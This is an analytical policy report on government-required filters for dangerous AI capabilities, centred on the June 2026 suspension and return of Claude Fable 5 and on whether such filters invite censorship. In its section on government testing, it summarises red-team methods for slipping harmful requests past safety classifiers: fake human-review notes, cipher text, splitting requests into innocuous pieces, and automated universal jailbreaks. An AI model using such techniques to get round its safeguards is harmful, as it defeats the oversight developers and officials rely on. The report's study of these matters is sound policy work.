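# Government-Required Filters on Dangerous AI Capabilities and the Risk of Censorship

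## What an output filter is, and which governments require one

An output filter is any mechanism that stops an AI system from giving certain answers. Developers build some filters into the model by training it to refuse, and run others as separate programs that can cut an answer off. They introduced most of these filters voluntarily, to keep their products from helping with crimes and weapons. As models got better at finding flaws in software and explaining laboratory work, governments became more interested in what the filters stop and how reliably. A *required filter* is one that the developer must keep because of a law, an official order or a condition it has agreed with officials.

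Critics of required filters fear that a government that can decide what a model refuses will eventually extend the refusals to subjects it merely dislikes. Supporters answer that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons could do enough damage to justify narrow, enforceable limits. Others would rather check who is asking and constrain officials with procedural rules. Few users ever see these filters, so this section begins by explaining how they work.

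### One request and the safeguards around it

A security engineer at a firm that makes scheduling software for clinics might paste the code for the login page into a chatbot and ask whether it contains flaws that an intruder could use. Security staff ask for this kind of check all the time, and intruders presumably do too.

The first safeguard was in place long before the engineer typed anything, because developers filter the text a language model learns from before training it. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes the usual tools: lists of blocked words and websites, and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. A model cannot reproduce information missing from its training text unless someone teaches it later or supplies the material in the conversation. This filtering hardly matters in the engineer's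 case, because a developer that deleted every text about software flaws would also delete much of what a model needs to write secure code. Removing data makes more sense for a narrow subject, such as how to handle a particular virus.

After the first round of training, the developer can also train the model to refuse some requests. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the main model to score well on those predictions. If people preferred a refusal whenever someone asked for help with a break-in, the model learns to refuse such requests. Other methods start from written principles and need fewer human comparisons. With any of these methods, the engineer might get a careful review of the code or a polite refusal, and the wording of the question can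 determine which. Ball and Hackemann point out that these changes are shallower than changes to the training text. Further training can remove them, and users can get around them with a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its filters.

Developers therefore add *safety classifiers*: separate, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous. An unusually detailed account of one set comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should stop and what they should let through. The list has four categories:

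- *Prohibited use* covers ransomware, other malware, and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
- *High-risk dual use* covers work such as penetration testing (authorized break-ins that test a system's defences) and the writing of exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. *Dual use* means useful for both harmful and legitimate purposes. Anthropic blocks this category for now.
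- *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- *Benign use* includes debugging, repairing known flaws, reading logs and studying for a certificate. The classifiers should leave it alone, and sometimes do not.

Where the engineer's question falls on this list depends on the flaw in the login page. If the page contains a common mistake that any scanner would catch, the request is low-risk. If it contains a subtle flaw that other widely available models would miss, the same request is high-risk, and Anthropic wants it blocked. If the engineer then asks for a working exploit, perhaps to convince a sceptical manager, that request is also high-risk.

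The request's category depends on *uplift*, which is how much further a person gets toward a harmful goal with the model than with the other tools and information they could use. Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw at that moment, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. A model that finds it today provides no uplift, because every scanner detects it. Since the uplift from the same answer depends on the alternatives, the proper boundary of the filter shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model.

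A classifier has to draw this line from the text alone, and it will sometimes be wrong. It scores each exchange, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets it low enough to create a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models and accepted more *over-blocking*, the refusal of harmless or lawful requests, as a result.

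If the engineer gets an answer, the developer can still review the account afterwards. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls as further safeguards alongside training and classifiers. Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single message shows. For example, one clinic's login page looks routine, but login pages from two hundred unrelated clinics in one evening do not. The company cannot take back an answer, but it can close the account before giving another. Access controls could help the engineer. Under *vetted access*, a company gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity or profession it has checked. Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking high-risk work "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

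These layers differ greatly in how hard they are to change, which matters as soon as a government wants a change. Ball and Hackemann compare three of them:

| Layer | Access needed to change it | Computing power | Ease of change | Depth of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | The original training process | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Trained refusals | The model's parameters | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
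| Controls at run time, including classifiers | The running service | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

When an official raises a concern, a company can tighten a classifier without retraining the model, and can loosen it again just as easily. This makes classifiers the natural focus for governments. But rules about classifiers are effective only for models that people use through a company's own service. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the classifier.

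### From a test result to a blocked answer

Governments usually become involved through a *capability evaluation*, a test that estimates whether a model has a dangerous capability and how strong it is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) do much of this testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how closely the company was working with both by September 2025. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so their testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against the safeguards.

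The testers found that they could get a harmful request past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, by writing the harmful text in cipher, or by breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which works across many kinds of harmful request. Another universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. Throughout, the testers could see the classifiers' scores and had the company's detailed content policies, including specific prohibited requests.

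All of this was voluntary, and the testers were looking for holes in the filters, not proposing new subjects to block. Still, government staff knew in detail what one company chose to block, and their findings led the company to enforce those limits more strictly without being ordered to.

The government becomes more involved when an official body decides from a test result that a capability is dangerous. This takes judgement, because counting the flaws a model finds doesn't establish how many are too many. Under the US executive order of June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that judgement about hacking ability. Officials can then make a safeguard a condition of release, formally or informally, because they can delay or withdraw something the developer wants. Finally, the developer sets the threshold at which its classifier blocks. The engineer with the login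 page meets only this last step and may reasonably blame the company, but the company chose its threshold knowing what officials had found and what they might do if the filter failed again.

No official in this chain has to write down which answers are forbidden. That is only partly reassuring for anyone worried about censorship, because people could read and object to a short official list of banned subjects, even though it would be crude. A classifier's threshold is much harder to inspect, and the reasons for it may come partly from a classified test and partly from an unrecorded conversation.

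Anthropic has tried to make one part of the chain more explicit. Together with the safeguards list it published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, so that companies and governments can discuss one in the same terms. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
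- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the answer to the first question is "no further at all", the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. This rule guards against overreaction to a model that repeats what scanners already find. However, the draft lets assessors raise the calculated level at their discretion, for instance when no fix is in sight, but never lower it. If officials adopted the scale unchanged, the errors it allowed would mostly lead to stricter filtering.

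### How much choice the company has

The word "require" covers very different situations. In the plainest case, a statute names content that an AI system must not produce, which leaves the developer little to interpret and no lawful alternative. China's 2023 rules for generative AI do this, and their prohibitions extend to political speech.

A government can also restrict a single model by official decision. On June 12, 2026, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that, according to the company, the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. A decision like this is compulsory but does not describe an acceptable filter, so the developer has to negotiate or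 guess how much blocking will satisfy the government.

The weakest form of compulsion is also the hardest to see. A company may adopt a filter freely and later feel unable to loosen it, perhaps because an official has praised the filter, asked about it, or recently punished a competitor. Lawyers use the term *informal pressure*, or jawboning in American usage, when government threats or requests outside any formal order lead a private company to restrict speech. A filter that a company keeps only out of caution falls outside the definition of a required filter, because nobody has ordered it and the company has not agreed with anyone to keep it, but it affects the engineer in the same way.

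Outsiders can rarely tell this last situation from ordinary prudence. Anthropic says it blocks high-risk security work because it cannot yet tell good users from bad ones, which is a sensible reason whether or not a government is involved. The company also has commercial reasons to avoid a scandal and to avoid annoying its customers. Evidence of pressure would have to be more specific than the existence of a strict filter. Examples would be a request from an official or a filter that the company tried to relax and then kept.

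### The European Union: a duty to reduce risk

No rule on dangerous AI capabilities in force in the EU or the United States in December 2026 requires developers to block specific, listed answers. The EU rules come closest in practice.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. Experts drafted the accompanying guidance on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Article 55 requires those companies to test their models, including with simulated attacks, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to protect the models against theft, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission.

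The word "mitigate" leaves the means to the company, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of the detail. The Code is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in some other way that it complies with the Act. But the Commission has given companies a reason to prefer the Code. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the Code and has told them they can count on "increased trust". Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act by demanding information, demanding access to a model or having a model recalled.

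The Code directs signatories to four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system
- harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort what people believe or do

Harmful manipulation differs from weapons and cyberattacks because it works through persuasion, which campaign speeches, sermons and health advertisements also use. A filter for weapons or cyberattacks looks for technical content, and experts can often agree on whether a given answer would help an attacker. A classifier for manipulation would have to tell wrongful influence from the ordinary kind. A company could also reduce the risk without filtering any topic, for example by watching for networks of accounts that send out personalized propaganda. Manipulation is probably where European safety rules could most easily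 spread into political speech, but the Code's inclusion of this risk is not evidence that they have.

The Code requires a process that will usually lead a company to adopt a filter, rather than requiring the filter itself. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Once leading companies use classifiers to block help with weapons, a signatory that used none would need to explain why. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, gives an example of such a process. It is a sample internal rulebook for a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the Code. In the August 2025 version, the developer compares its test results with fixed tiers of risk, judges whether its safeguards are strong enough for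 the tier, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards include filtered training data and staged access. A regulator reviewing that decision would assess whether the risk was low enough, and the filter would be part of the company's evidence.

The separate duty to report incidents requires only disclosure. LawAI observes that the Act defines a "serious incident" by outcomes such as death, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property, and that "property" here seems to mean physical objects. An AI system's break-in to another company's computers might not qualify if it damaged nothing tangible. The Commission's guidelines extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts.

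### California and New York: publish a plan

The state laws rely mainly on public disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar requirements. Neither law requires developers to block any answers.

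SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but LawAI argues that the reporting threshold is too high. The category for catastrophic harm begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but a company that does less risk assessment has less to report.

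Besides requiring disclosure, SB 53 obliges a large developer to follow the framework it has published, or face a civil penalty, and to publish its reasons for any material change. If a company's framework promises classifiers against help with biological weapons, the company cannot drop them to win back frustrated biologists without publicly amending the framework and explaining why. California thus enforces filters that companies have written for themselves. This carries less risk of censorship than a state list of topics, because the company picks the topics, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

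The law may soon change. Governor's order N-9-26 instructs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a wider definition of the incidents that developers must report. LawAI's proposals would also require developers to report near misses and would give the state power to investigate, but they don't list content to block.

### Washington: voluntary review and a moral promise

Federal policy rests on two documents from 2026, both voluntary. The first is the executive order of June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners,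 and may choose those partners together with officials. The order covers only cyber capabilities, not biology or chemistry. It sets no standard for refusals or classifiers and does not mention filters.

The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only the powers that the section creates, not those that officials already hold under other laws. The export-control directive against Anthropic followed ten days later, and a developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review would have noticed the sequence. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which the law firm Ropes & Gray published in the month of the order, describes the arrangement as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications.

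The details of the review are largely secret. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House that week. On September 9 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to President Trump to ask for the text. The order does not require a filter, but officials could still make a safeguard a condition of a smooth review, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether they do.

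The second document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the president on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Under the accord, each company is to set up internal controls, assign an internal team to check them, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

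The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the first part of the accord, under which the controls are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Monitoring a capability does not mean blocking it. The companies also promise that their models will not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, but this concerns what a model does by itself and has little to do with how it answers the engineer. The accord therefore calls for a risk process. A company could meet that commitment with classifiers and probably will, since it already has them.

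The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows that turning the measures into law may one day make sense (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement.

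*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines added to the promises in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held the board committee's first meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

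Auditors check whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company that wanted to narrow its safety margin and let more engineers' requests through could write the narrower margin into its standards, and an auditor would then check the classifier against those standards. But an outside auditor and a board committee would see the change, and it would come a few months after the government had forced a competitor's model off the market over a single jailbreak.

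## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release to comply with the government's order. The model returned nineteen days later with a stricter classifier, which the company had built while working with officials. The episode is the closest the US government has visibly come to deciding what an AI model may answer. Most of the negotiation was private, though, and the two sides still disagree about what started it.

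### The launch

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 was for members of Project Glasswing, a small group of organizations that defend important software and infrastructure, and Fable 5 was for the general public. Anthropic said the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly any human expert. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing those capabilities, so a gap in the safeguards mattered more than the same gap would in a weaker model.

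Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the use of one model's answers to train a copy of it. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The biology and chemistry classifier was especially overbroad. It sent most questions on those subjects to the older model, because Anthropic preferred releasing Fable early to waiting for a precise filter.

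Outside testers, who were paid for finding flaws, had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Britain's AISI had made some progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic wrote at the time that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks entirely, but hoped to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

According to sources close to Anthropic, US officials knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites one such source, who said the company had notified the government several times and met no objection. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a stronger claim, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

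Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed use for "all lawful purposes", citing autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House also threatened export controls around the start of June, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the earlier Mythos model.

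### The order of June 12

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had got past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with the White House. It also cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios. A White House official said the administration checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof".

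The two sides give different accounts of Friday. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at first could not reach its chief executive, Dario Amodei, because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic calls the retreat story "absolutely false". A person close to the company says officials first asked for Amodei around noon and were talking to him within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. Both sides agree that Amodei spoke with senior officials that afternoon and did not persuade them.

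At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, says that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reports that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern deploying the models. Lutnick probably named a general danger but not the incident behind the order.

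The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick relied on export-control law, though experts doubted that it covers remote use of a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other department had formally reviewed the order and that none needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading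 the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI.

### Two accounts of the trigger

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version in a post the day after the order. He wrote that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Another source familiar with the government's thinking accused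 the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by pausing access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, called the finding narrow and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that if regulators recalled every model with a weakness of this size, nobody could release a new one.

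Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), followed on June 30 and added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how a flaw could be exploited. That makes the administration's alarm easier to understand, since exploit writing is in the high-risk category that Anthropic itself wants to block. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought this ability was what had worried the White House. He said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that such demonstrations give attackers a blueprint but also help security teams understand and fix the flaw. He added that only the Mythos models could turn them into fully automated attacks.

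By then Anthropic had also tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. On these results, the reported answers gave an attacker almost no extra help, because Kimi, an open-weight model, could have provided the same help without the attacker having to bypass a filter.

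Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but an outside expert also supported it. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. However, Anthropic had chosen her, and she soon signed a public letter taking its side.

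The tests also don't address part of the administration's worry. They show that these particular answers were available elsewhere, but not how much more the same method could have drawn out of Fable with a harder target. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model behind different filters, an official could reasonably worry more about the bypass itself than about the first answers it produced. An administration official made roughly this argument, saying that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The best rebuttal to that would be an example of Fable doing something through the bypass that weaker models cannot do, and neither side's public account contains one.

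Sacks's claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw is harder to assess. Amodei evidently argued that the problem did not justify withdrawing the model. But the company took more than two weeks to return with a retrained classifier. If the deadline to fix the model or withdraw it really was 90 minutes, withdrawal was the only option.

Some reports suggested other motives. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their conversations. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, but Pete Hegseth, the defense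 secretary, publicly celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Hegseth's reaction made the order look less like a purely technical judgement, though it is not evidence that Lutnick acted because of the dispute.

### The security experts' letter

On Sunday, June 14, Stamos and other security specialists published "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening and over 100 within days, including executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia.

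The signatories asked the government to lift the order and to regulate such models through a more open process. They argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability, and that defenders had lost their best tools while attackers kept theirs. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

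AI Village, a community that organizes public attempts to break AI systems at the hacker conference DEF CON, helped draft the letter. Its own statement, *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), accepts that states may regulate AI companies and that determined attackers can get past guardrails, as AI Village members have demonstrated at several events. But it argues that all language models share this weakness, so a rule demanding perfect resistance could not be applied consistently. The group added that many of the volunteers who maintain widely used open-source software are not US citizens and increasingly need AI tools to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

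The signatories know far more than most people about how defenders work, and their argument about the harm caused by the shutdown is strong. Their evidence about the bypass is weaker. Moussouris had read Amazon's report, but AI Village based its description on Anthropic's public statement. The phrase "not uniquely good" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim, two weeks later, that Mythos 5 was better at this work than any other model. The letter is therefore more persuasive about Fable with its filters working than about the underlying model.

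### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, with Cairncross attending. Talks continued almost daily. Lutnick made the first concession on June 26, in a letter that let Anthropic's foreign employees and organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again and to alter the list "at any time".

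Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that he addressed the letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Reuters also saw the letter, and DW relays that Lutnick tied the decision to commitments Anthropic had made. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, lists three: detecting and addressing security risks proactively, helping to develop standards for future models, and reporting malicious activity to the government. The list does not mention a classifier, a threshold or a forbidden subject, although a promise to "address security risks" is broad enough to include them.

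Anthropic published its own, longer set of undertakings the same day:

- *Early access.* Before releasing a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give designated government partners both the model and its safeguards, so that they can test them independently. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
- *Rapid notice.* The company will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will hand over the safeguards it builds in response for testing. It will also share its threat reports before publishing them.
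- *Joint research.* Dedicated teams will work on priorities shared with the government, and the company will supply computing power for government testing.
- *A common standard.* Anthropic will help officials and competitors to develop a voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

The company said these commitments combined existing work with new proposals. Its 2025 account of working with CAISI and AISI shows that government testers had been examining its safeguards long before the suspension, so the list cannot be read simply as concessions made in exchange for Fable's return.

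Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier trained to recognize the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, which the company acknowledged at once. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. For this technique, the filter therefore seems to have had less effect on what a user can learn than on which model answers. It may still have been worth having if the technique could have been extended to harder targets.

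### Who set the new boundary

Anthropic says that it worked closely with the government while training the new classifier, and that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The model returned the day after the controls ended. But according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

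In *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, SpeechMap, a project that measures what AI models refuse to discuss, interprets the episode as the start of a government-negotiated limit on speech. It also concludes that the Commerce Department reviewed and approved the classifier's thresholds, and that Anthropic "cannot meaningfully remove or loosen them".

The first conclusion is partly reasonable. Officials who test a model's safeguards and then approve the model have, in practice, accepted the threshold at which its classifier blocks. But they may not have chosen that threshold. Nobody has published a government request for a particular setting, and Anthropic could have responded to government pressure by proposing the stricter classifier itself, as the quickest way to get its model back.

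The claim that Anthropic cannot loosen the filter depends on what the company would expect to happen if it tried. It had some reason to worry. Lutnick had written in June that he might adjust the controls, and Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they avoided the review process in the June 2 executive order. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the administration's request. But none of the published commitments requires Anthropic to ask permission before relaxing a classifier. The filter that returned on July 1 was probably required in practice, at least for a while, but the public record does not prove it.

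### What later releases changed

Anthropic loosened its biology filter first. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 7, 2026) reported that a rewritten classifier sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model. Fable could now help with ordinary medical and educational questions, but still not with professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This is weak evidence about the government's control over the company, because the June dispute was about hacking.

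The next version, Fable 5.1, is a better test. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, which was the main activity in Amazon's report. The company expected the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool, Claude Code, to intervene around 60% less often per session. Fable 5.1 still hands over requests to write exploits, conduct penetration tests or scan compiled programs for flaws. Amazon's researchers could therefore get most of their June results, though not the exploit demonstration, simply by asking.

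Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity filter within months, on the same point that had led to the shutdown. The strong form of SpeechMap's prediction was therefore wrong. A weaker form could still be true, that the company can relax a filter as long as officials don't object. Anthropic had promised to show the government new models and safeguards before release, so officials may well have seen this change in advance. Anthropic did not mention their approval in its announcement.

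The government's role is more visible in decisions about who may use the less restricted models. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop its access programme for biologists and enrol the first participants. At launch, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and the company was coordinating with officials on admitting others. Anthropic offers the later Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations through its verification programmes, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Security teams can also apply to use advanced hacking-related capabilities on several other Anthropic models. A penetration tester whose requests Fable blocks can now apply for an exemption, and the government helps decide how widely Anthropic grants exemptions for its strongest models.

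## The argument that required filters open a way to censorship

SpeechMap, one of the sharpest critics of the settlement over Fable 5, accepts that nobody in the dispute was trying to suppress speech. The Commerce Department was worried about exploit code, and Anthropic wanted its model back. Critics object to what the two sides left behind: a working method for changing what an AI model will answer, which officials could later apply to other subjects. The argument is spread across several authors. Put together, it has six premises:

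1. The machinery works on any topic. A company that can train a classifier to recognize exploit code can train one to recognize criticism of a president.
2. Whoever defines danger sets the boundary. "Dangerous" has no fixed technical meaning, so a filter covers whatever the person in authority counts as dangerous.
3. The talks and the evidence are often secret. Officials can rely on classified tests and make requests in private, so outsiders cannot check whether the danger justifies the filter.
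4. Nobody outside can tell a company's choice from a state demand. The refusal looks the same to the user either way.
5. Companies over-comply. A firm that could lose a product by blocking too little, but only annoys some customers by blocking too much, will block too much.
6. Later officials inherit the power. They take over the testing arrangements and the precedent, whatever their predecessors intended.

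The conclusion is that a filter requirement introduced to block help with weapons and hacking gives the state a way to restrict lawful discussion of other subjects, and that the public may not be able to tell when the state does so.

### SpeechMap on refusals as restraints

SpeechMap's essay "Algorithmic Prior Restraint" contains some version of all six premises. It also argues that a restriction is harder to fight when nobody meant it to restrict speech. American courts have doctrines for cases where officials pressure a company to silence someone. According to SpeechMap, these doctrines cover coercion or encouragement aimed at expression, and in June 2026 the government was aiming at something else. Amazon, the Commerce Department and Anthropic each acted for a defensible reason, and people who write about computer security then found some of their questions blocked. SpeechMap describes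 this as restriction with "no accountability hook", since the writers had no rule to challenge and no official who had ruled against them, and a single refusal is too small to be worth a lawsuit.

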